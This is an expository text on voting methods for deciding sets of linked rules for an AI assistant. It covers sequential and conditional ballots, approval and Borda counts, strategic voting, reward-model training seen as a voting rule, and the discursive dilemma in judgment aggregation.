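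A voter who wants doses in any case, but wants an age check only if doses pass, can vote without guessing when the rule on doses comes first. Dana has to guess in either order, because her view of each rule depends on the other. No order avoids guessing for the three cautions either. With two rules, 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings meet the condition for any one order, compared with 8 that are independent, so the condition is easier to meet than independence but still excludes half the rankings. All voters also have to meet it for the same order. If some people's view of doses depends on the age check while other people's view of the age check depends on doses, somebody will have to guess whichever rule comes first.

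When an order is safe and people vote honestly, voting in sequence selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. As with separate counting, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner to the combination that differs from it only on the current rule. These voters' preference on that rule doesn't depend on later rules, so in each vote they choose the Condorcet winner's answer.

The condition doesn't guarantee a good result when there is no Condorcet winner. Conitzer and Xia find that the winner's Borda score can then fall about as far below the highest available score as it can under separate counting with independent preferences.

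As with separate counting, the result is much better if voters also share an order of importance and care more about each rule than about all later ones combined. Conitzer and Xia show that in this case voting in order always selects a Condorcet winner, even if a voter's preference on a later rule depends on earlier results, and no outcome's Borda score is more than about one and a half times the winner's. They get similar results when the order branches, with the result on one rule determining which rule comes next, if all voters share the same branching order of importance.

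Many committees put the big decisions first. Xia and colleagues mention hiring committees that fill a full professorship before a junior post, and co-owners of a building who decide on a lift before minor matters. For an AI system, voters would decide whether it gives medication doses at all before voting on the wording of a warning. The pilot can test whether people agree on which rule in a group matters most by asking each of them.

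### Conditional ballots

A *conditional ballot* collects the if-then answers in a single sitting. For two rules, it has three questions: whether the voter wants rule 1, whether she wants rule 2 if rule 1 passes, and whether she wants rule 2 if rule 1 fails. The organiser counts the votes on rule 1 first, then counts only the rule 2 answers that match the result. Suppose the 200 people in the pilot table were the electorate, with doses as rule 1 and the age check as rule 2. The age check would pass by 130 to 70 if doses passed, and fail by 120 to 80 if doses failed.

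With honest voters and a safe order, this gives the same result as sequential voting. Dana won't regret her vote on rule 2, since she can answer yes if doses pass and no if they fail. But she still has to vote on rule 1 without knowing whether the age check will pass. If she votes yes and the electorate then rejects the check, she gets doses without a check, which is her worst result.

With three rules, each voter answers seven questions: one about the first rule, two about the second and four about the third. Researchers in artificial intelligence call such a set of answers a conditional preference network, or CP-net. Xia and colleagues give the example of a voter who opposes rule 1, wants rule 2 only if rule 1 passes, and wants rule 3 only if both of the others pass. Her favourite combination is NNN, so an ordinary ballot would record only three no votes. Each of her seven answers compares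 combinations that differ on one rule. The eight combinations form 28 pairs, and chaining these comparisons shows which combination she prefers in every pair except NNY and NYN.

The number of questions limits the method. Ten rules that might all depend on one another would need 1,023 questions. If the pilot supports splitting them into two groups of three and two groups of two, 20 questions are enough. If each rule depends on at most one earlier rule, the ten rules need at most 19 questions, even if they form an unbroken chain.

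### Strategic voters

Sequences give voters a reason to be tactical that separate counting lacks when everyone's preferences are independent. Xia and colleagues illustrate this with three residents who vote on a swimming pool and then on a tennis court:

- Resident 1: both > court alone > pool alone > neither
- Resident 2: pool alone > both > court alone > neither
- Resident 3: court alone > neither > pool alone > both

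Voting on the pool before the court is safe, because nobody's wish for the pool depends on the court. If all three residents vote honestly, the pool passes two to one. Residents 2 and 3 then reject the court, so only the pool passes, which is Resident 1's third choice. Resident 1 can do better by voting against the pool, although she wants it whatever happens to the court. The pool then fails, the court passes, and she gets her second choice. This works because the result on the pool changes how her neighbours vote on the court, even though her own preferences are independent.

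Xia and colleagues study what happens when every voter reasons like this and knows everyone else's preferences. Working backwards, voters know which of two combinations would win each possible final vote, so they treat the vote before it as a choice between the two winners, and so on back to the first rule. The process is therefore equivalent to a knockout tournament of head-to-head majority votes, in which the order of the rules determines how the combinations are paired.

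A Condorcet winner wins such a tournament whatever the draw. In the three-cautions example, strategic voters would choose YYN under all six voting orders. If the referral came first, group C would foresee that passing it leads to YNY, its third choice, and that rejecting it leads to YYN, its second. Its 25 members would join group A in voting no, and the referral would fail by 65 to 35. In this example, the organiser can change the result by choosing the order only if voters don't look ahead.

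When there is no Condorcet winner, looking ahead no longer protects voters from the person who sets the order. Xia and colleagues construct an electorate in which each of the six possible orders of voting on three rules produces a different result. They also prove that, with four or more rules, there are electorates in which every combination wins under some order. For four rules, 158 voters are enough.

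They measure how bad a result can be by how the voter who likes it most ranks it. If she ranks it near the bottom, so does everyone else. The table gives her ranking in the worst case, counting up from her least favourite combination.

| Voters | Three rules (8 combinations) | Ten rules (1,024 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, with any preferences | 3rd from the bottom | 7th from the bottom |
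| Honest, in a safe order | 4th from the bottom | Between 32nd and 64th from the bottom |
| Honest or strategic, when earlier rules always matter more | 7th from the bottom | 769th from the bottom |

In the worst case with ten rules and strategic voters, there are 969 other combinations that every voter prefers to the result. At least one voter must rank the result 7th from the bottom or higher, because it has to win ten head-to-head votes, one in each round of the tournament. More than half of the voters prefer it in each of these votes, so the average voter prefers it to more than five of its ten opponents, which means at least one voter prefers it to at least six.

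A safe order does little to help when voters are strategic. With ten rules, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and even the most satisfied voter may rank the result between 7th and 10th from the bottom. Changing the order may not help either. Xia and colleagues construct an electorate in which every order leads to the same result, which every voter ranks among the bottom 12 combinations.

These proofs show that terrible results can happen, but not how often. The electorates are artificial, and none of the worst cases for strategic voters has a Condorcet winner, since the tournament would have selected it. It is also a strong assumption that voters know everyone's preferences. Xia and colleagues call it their most significant one, but point out that dropping it can't rule out the bad cases, because a more general theory would still have to cover voters with full knowledge. If a thousand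 members of the public vote on chatbot rules, most won't know enough to work backwards. An organised group might, particularly if the vote's organiser publishes detailed pilot results beforehand. The table also supports keeping groups of rules small, since with two rules, even the worst case leaves someone with her second choice out of four.

### What the methods cost

For a group of three rules, each voter answers three questions over three rounds when voting in sequence, or seven questions in one round with a conditional ballot. People can vote on separate groups at the same time, so voting in sequence on ten rules in groups of up to three also takes only three rounds. If all the voters are in one online session, the organiser can announce each round's result within minutes.

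Some people will drop out between rounds held weeks apart. Lacy and Niou's survey had 1,308 respondents in its first wave in the spring of 2004, 947 in the early autumn and 717 in the final wave, not counting new recruits. Such losses could change a result if people who lost an earlier vote are more likely to leave. In the three-cautions example, suppose all 25 members of group C gave up after the warning passed against their wishes. The majority for the clarifying question would shrink from 65–35 to 40–35, and six absences from group A would then reverse it. The organiser should report turnout for each round and check whether people on the losing side dropped out more often.

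Conditional ballots avoid this problem, but voters have to imagine outcomes, which is harder than reacting to a result. These ballots also don't reduce the organiser's power over the order, because somebody still has to decide which rule voters answer without conditions.

That power is the most serious drawback when a developer both writes the rules and runs the vote. The best defence is to use the pilot to set the order. Rules that don't depend on others go first, followed by the rules that depend on them. Where dependence doesn't settle the order, the more important rule goes first. The organiser should publish the order and the reasons for it before voting starts. If the pilot gives no clear order, a public random draw at least stops anyone from choosing the result. For the three cautions, a draw would give YYN with a probability of two-thirds and YNY with a probability of one-third. The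 organiser could also use the pilot to work out which results the different orders would produce. If there are only two, a head-to-head vote between them would make the order irrelevant, and in this example YYN would win.

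## Voting on whole combinations by approval or by Borda count

In sequential votes and on conditional ballots, people still vote on one rule at a time. An organiser can instead put complete combinations on the ballot, so that voters on the three cautions for health answers choose among eight options, from YYY to NNN. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* calls this "set-wise voting" and notes that any method for elections with several candidates will then work. If each voter picks just one combination, the ballots record only first choices. Approval voting and the Borda count record more about voters' preferences, and Brams and colleagues recommend them for groups of two or three related propositions.

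### Both ballots on the three cautions

In *approval voting*, each voter marks every combination she finds acceptable, and the combination with the most marks wins. In a *Borda count*, each voter ranks the combinations, each rank earns points, and the combination with the highest total wins. With eight combinations, first place earns 7 points, second place 6, and so on down to 0 for last place.

The table shows both methods applied to the 100 voters from the three-cautions example. Groups A, B and C have 40, 35 and 25 members. Each group wants a different pair of cautions, and everyone ranks the combination of all three last.

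| Combination | Borda points | Approvals if all mark one | If all mark two | If all mark three | If A marks two, B one and C three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYN | 640 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| YNY | 610 | 35 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| NYY | 550 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| YNN | 350 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NYN | 290 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NNY | 260 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NNN | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| YYY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

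YYN, the Condorcet winner, wins the Borda count because 40 voters rank it first and the other 60 rank it second. YYY, which won when the organiser counted each rule separately, gets no points.

The voters' preferences are the same in every column of the table, so the approval result depends only on how many combinations each group marks. If everyone marks two, YYN wins with the approval of all 100 voters. If everyone marks three, there is a three-way tie. In the last column, YNY wins by 100 to 65, although 65 of the 100 voters prefer YYN. Every ballot in the table is honest, meaning that nobody marks a combination while leaving out one she likes better.

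An organiser could try to even this out with a common standard, such as "mark everything you would prefer to having no cautions". Here all 100 voters would mark the same six combinations, so the vote would only rule out YYY and NNN. Telling everyone to mark exactly two gives a clear winner, but then a mark no longer means that the voter finds the combination acceptable.

### What voters can express

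The ballots now record information that separate yes-or-no votes miss. The second electorate of 100 people voted on each rule exactly as these voters did, but all of them ranked YYY second. YYY gets 600 Borda points in that electorate and wins, because no other combination can get more than 580, however voters rank the remaining six. It also gets 100 approvals if everyone marks two combinations. A separate count adopts YYY in both electorates because the votes on each rule are the same, while a Borda count adopts it only in the second, where people like it.

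Dana and Omar, who both voted yes to medication doses and yes to an age check, can also cast different ballots. Dana wants both rules or neither, so she can approve YY and NN. Omar wants the age check in any case, so he can approve YY and NY. A ranking gives the organiser more information, because it shows which of the two approved combinations each voter prefers and how they order the rest. Neither kind of ballot directly shows how strongly a voter feels. A Borda count treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from seventh to eighth, although a voter may care much more about one than the other.

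### Borda scores and the Condorcet winner

Each voter gives a combination one point for every combination they rank below it, so its Borda score is the total number of votes it would get in one-on-one contests against each of the others. YYN would get 65 votes against YNY, 75 against NYY and 100 against each of the other five, for a Borda score of 640.

A combination's Borda score is the total number of votes it gets in head-to-head contests against the others, so the Borda count partly agrees with head-to-head majorities. With 100 voters and eight combinations, the average score is 350, or 50 votes in each of seven contests. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than 50 votes in every contest, so its score is below average and it can't win. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, because it gets more than 50 votes in every contest, but another combination may score higher.

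For example, suppose that 100 people vote on adding a safety warning to every answer about medicines (rule 1) and advising the user to see a doctor in every such answer (rule 2):

- 60 voters: YN > NY > NN > YY
- 40 voters: NY > NN > YY > YN

YN is the first choice of a clear majority and beats every other combination by 60 to 40. But NY wins the Borda count by 240 to 180 when the ranks are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Separate counting does better by the Condorcet standard here because it selects YN, with rule 1 passing and rule 2 failing, each by 60 to 40.

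Whether NY is a bad result depends on what the vote is for. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 people rank YN last. An organiser who wants a policy that few users will hate might be glad of NY, but one who has promised that the majority will decide would have trouble defending it.

Preselecting a few combinations to keep a Borda ballot short can change the winner, even if it removes no serious contender. In the example, if the organiser dropped YY and NN, which nobody ranks first, YN would win by 60 to 40.

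Approval voting guarantees less. Suppose 40 people most want YY, 30 most want YN and 30 most want NY, and the 60 who prefer YN or NY all rank YY last. If everyone approves only their favourite, YY wins with 40 approvals, though it would lose to any other combination by 60 to 40. If the 60 opponents approve both YN and NY, those two combinations get 60 approvals each and YY loses. Lacy and Niou, who also evaluated set-wise voting, say that sequential voting and vote-trading rule out Condorcet losers.

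Chatbot developers use something close to a Borda count in training. In a common method, human annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators disagree, the scores rank answers by their average chance of winning a comparison, which is a Borda score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that real reward models are more constrained and can even rank an answer above one that every annotator prefers. Adding near-copies of an answer to the comparisons can also change other answers'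 scores. If developers first reduce the annotators' choices on each pair to a majority verdict, they get the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win and would choose YN in the example above. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that training methods act as voting rules even when designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

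### Tactical voting

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences. So do voters who rank combinations of rules. In the three-cautions example, group B most wants YNY but will get YYN, its second choice. If all 35 members of the group move YYN down one place, below NYY, YYN loses 35 points and YNY wins by 610 to 605. If they put YYN last, below even YYY, only six of them need to do it.

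The trick can backfire if others copy it. Suppose group A responds by ranking YNY, its most dangerous rival, below NYY. NYY then wins with 625 points, against 605 for YYN and 570 for YNY. The 75 members of groups A and B get their third choice, while group C, which voted honestly, gets its favourite.

Approval voting invites a different tactic, which is to mark fewer combinations. If everyone was going to mark two, group B could mark only YNY, which would then beat YYN by 75 to 65. This would work only if at least 26 of its members did it. If group A also marked only its favourite, YYN would win again, by 65 to 35. Group B's members can do this without misstating their preferences, and the organiser can't tell whether they marked one combination as a tactic or because they found only one acceptable. A voter never has a reason to leave her favourite unmarked, since marking it can only help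 it.

These examples depend on a particular electorate, but no method avoids the problem in general. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, start from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that when there are more than two possible results and voters may have any preferences, the only method that never rewards dishonesty is a dictatorship, in which one voter decides. Voters can't gain by voting tactically in separate majority votes if everyone's preference on each rule is independent of the other rules, but combination ballots are meant for cases where preferences are dependent.

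Teplova and Ianovski studied whether some voting methods are easier to manipulate than others. They compared versions of approval voting in which everyone marks the same fixed number of options, and versions of the Borda count in which only a voter's top few places earn points. For any two versions in the same family, they found that some electorates give a voter a reason to lie under the first but not the second, and other electorates do the reverse. The only exceptions were some Borda counts with two voters. An organiser therefore has no general reason to think that a shorter ranking, or a different number of marks, is safer.

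Information about other voters matters more in practice. Group B needs to know that YYN is the combination to beat. The organiser should therefore avoid publishing a pilot survey's full rankings before the vote.

### Effort

With three rules, a voter filling in an approval ballot decides whether each of the eight possible combinations is acceptable. That is about as many decisions as on a conditional ballot, which has seven questions. A full ranking determines the order of all 28 pairs of combinations.

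The evidence on how hard people find such ballots comes mostly from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on which local projects to fund. Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, timed 1,800 participants using different ballot formats. Participants found it easiest to approve up to a fixed number of projects, followed by choosing a set of projects that fits the budget, and then ranking. The advantage was modest, according to a survey of the field, *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023). Most formats took about the same time, and only ranking projects by value for money took significantly longer.

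People may not mind the slower ballots. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes earlier research in which participants rated a points-based format highly even though it took them more time. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) studied real budget votes on an online platform run from Stanford and found that voters spent longer on more complex ballots but were no more likely to abandon them.

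These findings probably understate how hard it is to rank combinations of rules. A resident who ranks a playground above a cycle lane is comparing two familiar things, but a voter who ranks YNN above NNY has to work out what each string means, imagine an assistant that follows it, and remember the other six combinations. The organiser can help by describing each combination in words, such as "adds a warning, but asks no question and makes no referral".

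Asking voters to rank only their top few combinations would also help. If each voter on the three cautions ranked only three, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, YYN would still win, with 240 points to 210 for YNY and 150 for NYY. The organiser would not learn how voters rank the rest, but here everyone's top three are the combinations with a realistic chance of winning.

### Separate counting as a coarse Borda count

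Separate majority voting is equivalent to a kind of Borda count, as mentioned in the discussion of indirect support. Brams and colleagues prove this with a simple scoring system. Each ballot gives every combination one point for each rule on which the two agree and takes away one point for each rule on which they disagree. Skipped rules don't count. With three rules, a complete ballot gives each combination 3, 1, −1 or −3 points.

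The combination with the highest total is always the one that wins rule by rule. To see why, add up the points one rule at a time instead of one ballot at a time:

*score of a combination* = the sum, over all rules, of (votes for its answer − votes for the opposite answer)

Each term depends only on the combination's answer to that one rule. The total is therefore largest when the combination has the more popular answer to every rule, and these are the answers that win under separate counting. If a rule is tied, both answers give the same total.

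In the three-cautions example, the yes side leads by 50 votes on the warning, 30 on the clarifying question and 20 on the referral. YYY therefore scores 50 + 30 + 20 = 100, and YYN scores 50 + 30 − 20 = 60. The ordinary Borda count instead gives YYN 640 points and YYY 0.

The two counts differ because counting separately means guessing most of each voter's ranking from her favourite combination. The table shows how the score treats the members of group A, who vote YYN.

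| Points from a YYN ballot | Combinations | Group A's actual ranking of them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | YYN | 1st |
| 1 | YYY, YNN, NYN | 8th, 4th, 5th |
| −1 | YNY, NYY, NNN | 2nd, 3rd, 7th |
| −3 | NNY | 6th |

Group A's last choice, YYY, gets more points than its second choice, YNY, because YYY differs from YYN on only one rule and YNY differs on two. The same happens in groups B and C. Each of the 100 ballots adds one point to the combination that the voter likes least.

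The score fits a voter's opinion perfectly if her preferences are independent and she cares equally about every rule, because each extra answer she agrees with is then worth the same to her. The scale becomes coarser as the number of rules grows. A complete ballot on ten rules sorts 1,024 combinations into only 11 levels.

### Three environmental propositions

Brams and colleagues looked for the same loss of information in real votes. They used about 1.67 million of the 1990 ballots from Los Angeles County and analysed only the votes on the three environmental measures. Proposition 130 would have restricted logging and authorised $742 million in bonds to buy redwood forests. Proposition 148 proposed $340 million for water projects, and Proposition 149 proposed $437 million for parks, recreation and wildlife.

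In the county, the forest measure passed by 48.7% to 43.9% and the parks measure by 45.7% to 42.1%, while the water measure failed by 42.2% to 43.8%. The remaining voters left the question blank. Only 5.9% of voters had chosen the winning combination of yes on forest and parks and no on water (YNY). Far more voted yes on all three (25.8%) or no on all three (25.3%).

The researchers then recounted the ballots in two ways. Both add up votes for whole combinations and treat a blank as support for both answers. In *approval aggregation*, a ballot gives one full vote to every combination it doesn't contradict. A voter who marks yes, yes and leaves the third question blank gives one vote to YYY and another to YYN. A voter who leaves two questions blank gives a full vote to each of four combinations. In *split aggregation*, each voter has one vote, divided equally among the same combinations. A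 voter with one blank gives half a vote to each of two combinations, and a voter with two blanks gives a quarter of a vote to each of four.

The table shows the results in thousands. The third column gives the score as agreements minus disagreements, which corresponds to the official way of counting.

| Combination | Ballots for exactly this combination | Agreements minus disagreements | Approval aggregation | Split aggregation |
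|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 430.8 | 132.4 | 549.3 | 473.8 |
| NNN | 422.9 | −132.4 | 487.4 | 445.8 |
| YNN | 129.7 | 27.4 | 206.2 | 153.4 |
| NYY | 128.2 | −27.4 | 197.5 | 151.7 |
| YNY | 99.2 | 186.8 | 201.6 | 134.6 |
| NYN | 64.1 | −186.8 | 121.3 | 82.8 |
| NNY | 54.6 | 27.0 | 116.4 | 75.0 |
| YYN | 49.6 | −27.0 | 127.2 | 73.3 |

YYY wins both recounts, while YNY comes fourth in one and fifth in the other. Blanks have little effect on this result. YYY wins mainly because more than four times as many people voted for it directly. Brams and colleagues call YNY a "dubious" compromise and suggest YNN as a better one because more voters chose it.

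The ballots can't support a conclusion that strong, because they record only first choices. YYY and YNY differ only on the water measure. If everyone had independent preferences, the 732,000 people who voted against that measure would prefer YNY, and the 705,000 who voted for it would prefer YYY. YNY, the official winner, would therefore beat YYY, the winner of both recounts, in a head-to-head vote. It would also beat YNN, by the majority that passed the parks measure. Brams and colleagues themselves think most of the people who voted YYY or NNN had largely independent preferences. A typical NNN voter would presumably rather have two of the measures pass than all three.

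The case for YYY would be stronger if many NNN voters disliked half-measures and ranked YYY second, but nobody asked them for their second choice. Brams and colleagues point out that more than three-quarters of voters gave the same response to the water and parks measures, counting a blank as a response, and treat this as evidence that voters saw the measures as related. But voters can give matching answers even if their preference on one measure doesn't depend on the outcome of the other.

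#### Blanks and approval voting

Approval aggregation is not approval voting, despite its name. On an approval ballot, Dana could approve only YY and NN. Under approval aggregation, she could support both only by leaving both questions blank, but her ballot would also count for YN and NY and so would not affect the result. Split aggregation has the same limitation.

Approval aggregation also gives voters who leave blanks a lot of influence. In an example from the same paper, three people vote yes on both of two rules, two vote no on rule 1 and skip rule 2, and two skip rule 1 and vote no on rule 2. Under separate counting, YY wins because each rule passes by 3 to 2. Under approval aggregation, NN wins by 4 votes to 3, although nobody voted NN. Under split aggregation, NN gets only 2 votes, so YY wins. Brams and colleagues prefer split aggregation for this reason. They also give a 24-voter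 example in which the three methods produce three different winners, but warn that people might fill in their ballots differently if they knew how the organiser would treat a blank.

Both recounts assume that a blank means the voter would accept either answer. It might equally mean that she didn't understand the question or, in many public-input exercises, that she never saw the statement. Organisers who want to know whether voters would accept either answer should include that option on the ballot.

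#### Untested in this election

The Californian data are therefore little evidence of how approval voting or a Borda count would have turned out. In *Voting on Referenda*, the published version of the paper, Brams and colleagues (1997) explain that they analysed the two recounts because they had no ballots on which to test the methods they recommend. They argue for those methods because of what the ballots let people express. Someone who wanted some environmental spending, but not too much, could have approved YYN, YNY and NYY, or ranked them at the top. Someone who wanted all of the spending or none of it could have approved YYY and NNN.

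### Choosing the groups

Brams and colleagues think people can rank at most about eight combinations, the number produced by three rules. They consider approval voting practical for somewhat more. They suggest dividing California's 28 propositions into about ten packages of two or three, which they estimate would give voters 60 to 90 combinations to consider. An organiser could split ten rules about AI into two groups of three and two groups of two, which would give voters 24 combinations in total. A single group of four rules would have 16 combinations.

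Someone has to choose the groups, and Brams and colleagues admit that principles for doing so would be hard to find, though they don't think the problem is insurmountable. If the organiser puts two linked rules in different groups, voters face the original problem again, because a ballot on one group can't depend on the result in another. The if-then questions from the pilot are the best available guide to grouping the rules. If a group is still too large, the organiser can offer only some of its combinations. The organiser then needs to publish a reason for the selection, because leaving out even unpopular combinations can change which one wins a Borda count.

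Extreme combinations may also gain at the expense of mixed ones. Brams and colleagues expect this from their two recounts, because people who want everything or nothing often agree on a single combination, while people in the middle spread their votes over several. Approval voting would not necessarily solve this. Suppose the 277,000 Californians who voted yes on exactly two of the environmental measures and no on the other had each approved all three such combinations. Each combination would have received 277,000 approvals from them, still far fewer than the 431,000 direct votes for YYY. A compromise could have won only with approvals from other voters too, such as the 248,000 who voted yes on exactly one measure and no on the other two. In a Borda count, even people who voted YYY or NNN would have had to rank the compromises, and those lower rankings would have counted toward the result.

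## When the approved rules contradict each other

So far, every combination of rules has been a possible result, and the methods have differed only over which one suits the voters best. When rules are logically linked, some combinations contradict themselves, so no system could follow them. Counting the votes on each rule separately can still produce one of these combinations, even if every voter's own answers are consistent. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) mention this risk in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, when they ask how to turn differing public input into a representative constitution.

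### A question about dangerous doses

In an invented example, three people vote on these propositions:

- *p*: The assistant must answer every lawful medical question.
- *q*: "How much of this drug is dangerous?" is a lawful medical question.
- *r*: The assistant must answer "How much of this drug is dangerous?"

Anyone who accepts *p* and *q* has to accept *r* as well.

| Voter | *p* | *q* | *r* |
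|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Tom wants the assistant to answer all medical questions, but he thinks this question is about poisoning, not medicine. Lena thinks it is a medical question, but she thinks the assistant should be free to decline some of those. All three positions, including Priya's, make sense. Of the eight combinations, only YYN is contradictory, and it wins when each item is counted separately.

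This is called the *discursive dilemma*. Majority votes on connected propositions can contradict each other even when every voter is consistent. The idea grew out of the *doctrinal paradox*, which the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described in courts with several judges. In their example, a defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge finds both, one finds only a contract, and one finds only a breach. The defendant wins by two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results.

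List and Pettit (2002) show in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that the problem arises well beyond courts. In one example, three workers will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each condition passes by two to one. Their votes on the conditions are YYN, YNY and NYY, the same as the ballots on the three cautions for health answers. The winning combination in the health example was only unpopular, but here it contradicts the workers' unanimous vote against the sacrifice.

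### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only method with this fault. List and Pettit ask whether any method can always produce a result that is *complete* (it takes a side on every proposition), *consistent* (it never accepts both a proposition and its opposite) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted). They want the method to meet three conditions:

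- Universal domain: the method works for every possible set of ballots, provided each voter's own answers are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters swap ballots with each other.
- Systematicity: the result on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and the same standard applies to all propositions.

They prove that no method meets all three and always gives such a result.

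Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it, so two propositions with equal support must get the same answer. In the table, *p*, *q* and "not *r*" each have two supporters, so the method must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three gives YYN, the contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the three opposites, which gives NNY.

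For the court, NNY is also a contradiction, because nobody can be liable without a contract and a breach. List and Pettit's proof covers cases like this, in which the third proposition means "*p* and *q*". The assistant's case needs one more step, because a group could require an answer to this question without accepting *p* or *q*. But a method that chose NNY would let one vote beat two on each proposition. If three other voters cast the consistent ballots YNY, NYY and NNN, then *p*, *q* and "not *r*" have one supporter each, so the method accepts all three and arrives at YYN again.

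Adding equal numbers of YYY and NNN voters extends the argument to any larger odd number of voters. With an even number, voters can split equally on *r*, and the method must then accept either both *r* and its opposite or neither.

List and Pettit find the first condition hard to dispute and the second compelling, but admit that systematicity is more controversial. It prevents a group from treating a general principle differently from a ruling on one case. Theorists are still extending such results to other kinds of statement, such as propositions about what is necessary or possible in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026).

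The theorem shows that separate counting can't guarantee a consistent result for every electorate, but separate counting does work for many. For example, it works when an odd number of voters can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the result matches that person's ballot, which is consistent. Priya, Tom and Lena can't be arranged like this. Priya alone accepts *r*, so she must stand at one end, but *p* requires Tom to be next to her and *q* requires Lena to be. Voters on AI rules might form such a line if their answers mostly reflect one attitude, such as caution, and an organiser with their complete ballots can check whether they do.

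### Ways out

In their lecture notes, Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) present each way around such theorems as relaxing one of the conditions. To compare these options, suppose 100 people vote, 40 as Priya does, 35 as Tom does and 25 as Lena does. Then *p* passes by 75 to 25, *q* passes by 65 to 35, and *r* fails by 60 to 40.

#### Decide only the premises

In a *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on *p* and *q* and accepts whatever follows. Both pass, so the assistant must answer, and the result is YYY. The developer gets a general rule it can apply to new questions, with reasons that a majority supports, but the procedure overrules the 60 people who voted against *r*, the only proposition that directly settles what the assistant does with this question.

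An organiser can accidentally cancel the vote against *r* by publishing only the propositions that passed. The list contains *p* and *q* and looks consistent, and anyone who applies it will conclude that the assistant must answer.

Whoever decides which propositions count as premises has considerable power. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about this, and that one person's conclusion may be another's premise. For example, someone who is sure that the assistant shouldn't have to discuss dangerous doses could take that as a premise and infer that *p* is too broad.

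The procedure also rewards tactical voting. If 26 of the people who vote like Tom switched to no on *p*, *p* would fail by 51 to 49. Nothing would then follow about *r*, so the organiser would have to hold a vote on *r*, which would fail. These voters would give up a general rule they support to avoid one application of it.

#### Decide only the conclusion

In a *conclusion-based procedure*, the group votes only on *r*, which fails. This follows the majority on the case at hand but doesn't explain the result, which is compatible with three complete combinations. Under YNN, the assistant must answer every lawful medical question, but this isn't one. Under NYN, this is one, but the assistant has no general duty to answer them. Under NNN, the assistant has no such duty, and this isn't a lawful medical question.

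A court can sometimes manage without an agreed reason because it only has to decide the dispute in front of it. But an assistant will get thousands of questions that nobody voted on, and the three combinations have different consequences for them. For example, someone who asks whether she can drink alcohol with antibiotics is entitled to an answer under YNN if her question is a lawful medical one, but not under NYN. Whoever writes the final text therefore decides how much of the general duty to keep.

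#### Give some propositions priority

A *priority procedure* takes the propositions in order. The group votes on each one unless earlier results logically settle it, an exception that the sequential votes described earlier don't have. The majority always decides the first two propositions, so the result depends only on which one comes last.

| Considered last | What the first two results imply | Result | Voters who cast this ballot |
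|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | The assistant must answer | YYY | 40 |
| *q* | This is not a lawful medical question | YNN | 35 |
| *p* | There is no general duty to answer | NYN | 25 |

Whoever sets the order can give any one of the three groups, even the smallest, exactly what it voted for. Dietrich and List (2007) prove in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that, under mild conditions, if the order can affect the result of such a procedure, voters can gain by misreporting their views.

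A priority procedure can even adopt a proposal that every voter opposes. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) describes a government of three members who agree that raising spending on education, health care and defence together would require higher taxes. Each member supports a different pair of the increases, and all three oppose a tax rise. If the government votes on spending first, each increase passes by two votes to one, and it has to raise taxes. If it votes on taxes first, it rules out a rise and has to drop whichever spending increase comes last.

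Some orders are easier to defend than others. When *q* comes last, the group concludes that a question isn't medical because most people don't want to require an answer to it. Dietrich and List give a more serious example, in which a government agrees that it should act against a country if and only if that country has weapons of mass destruction. If it first votes to act, it must then conclude that the weapons exist, even though most of its members believe they don't. Questions of fact and classification should therefore usually come before questions about what to do, which for the assistant means putting *r* last.

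List proves that deciding the propositions in different orders can lead to contradictory results only if the group's initial judgements, such as its separate majority votes, are inconsistent. An organiser can therefore count the votes on each proposition separately first and use a priority order only if the results are inconsistent.

List and Pettit also discuss giving one person the authority to resolve contradictions, perhaps only when they arise and subject to appeal. This relaxes anonymity. A company with the final say over its constitution already has this authority. A useful safeguard would be to make it publish the contradiction and the majority decision it overruled.

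#### Choose the closest consistent combination

A *distance-based procedure* chooses the consistent combination that differs from the ballots on the fewest answers in total. This is also the consistent combination with the highest score, counting agreements minus disagreements as before. The margins are 50 votes for *p*, 30 for *q* and 20 against *r*. YYN would score 100, but it is contradictory. YYY scores 50 + 30 − 20 = 60, YNN scores 40 and NYN scores 0, so YYY wins.

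Because only one combination is impossible here, the procedure reverses the closest vote. That seems fair, and nobody has to label anything a premise. But when only Priya, Tom and Lena vote, the margins are all equal, so YYY, YNN and NYN tie and somebody still has to choose among them.

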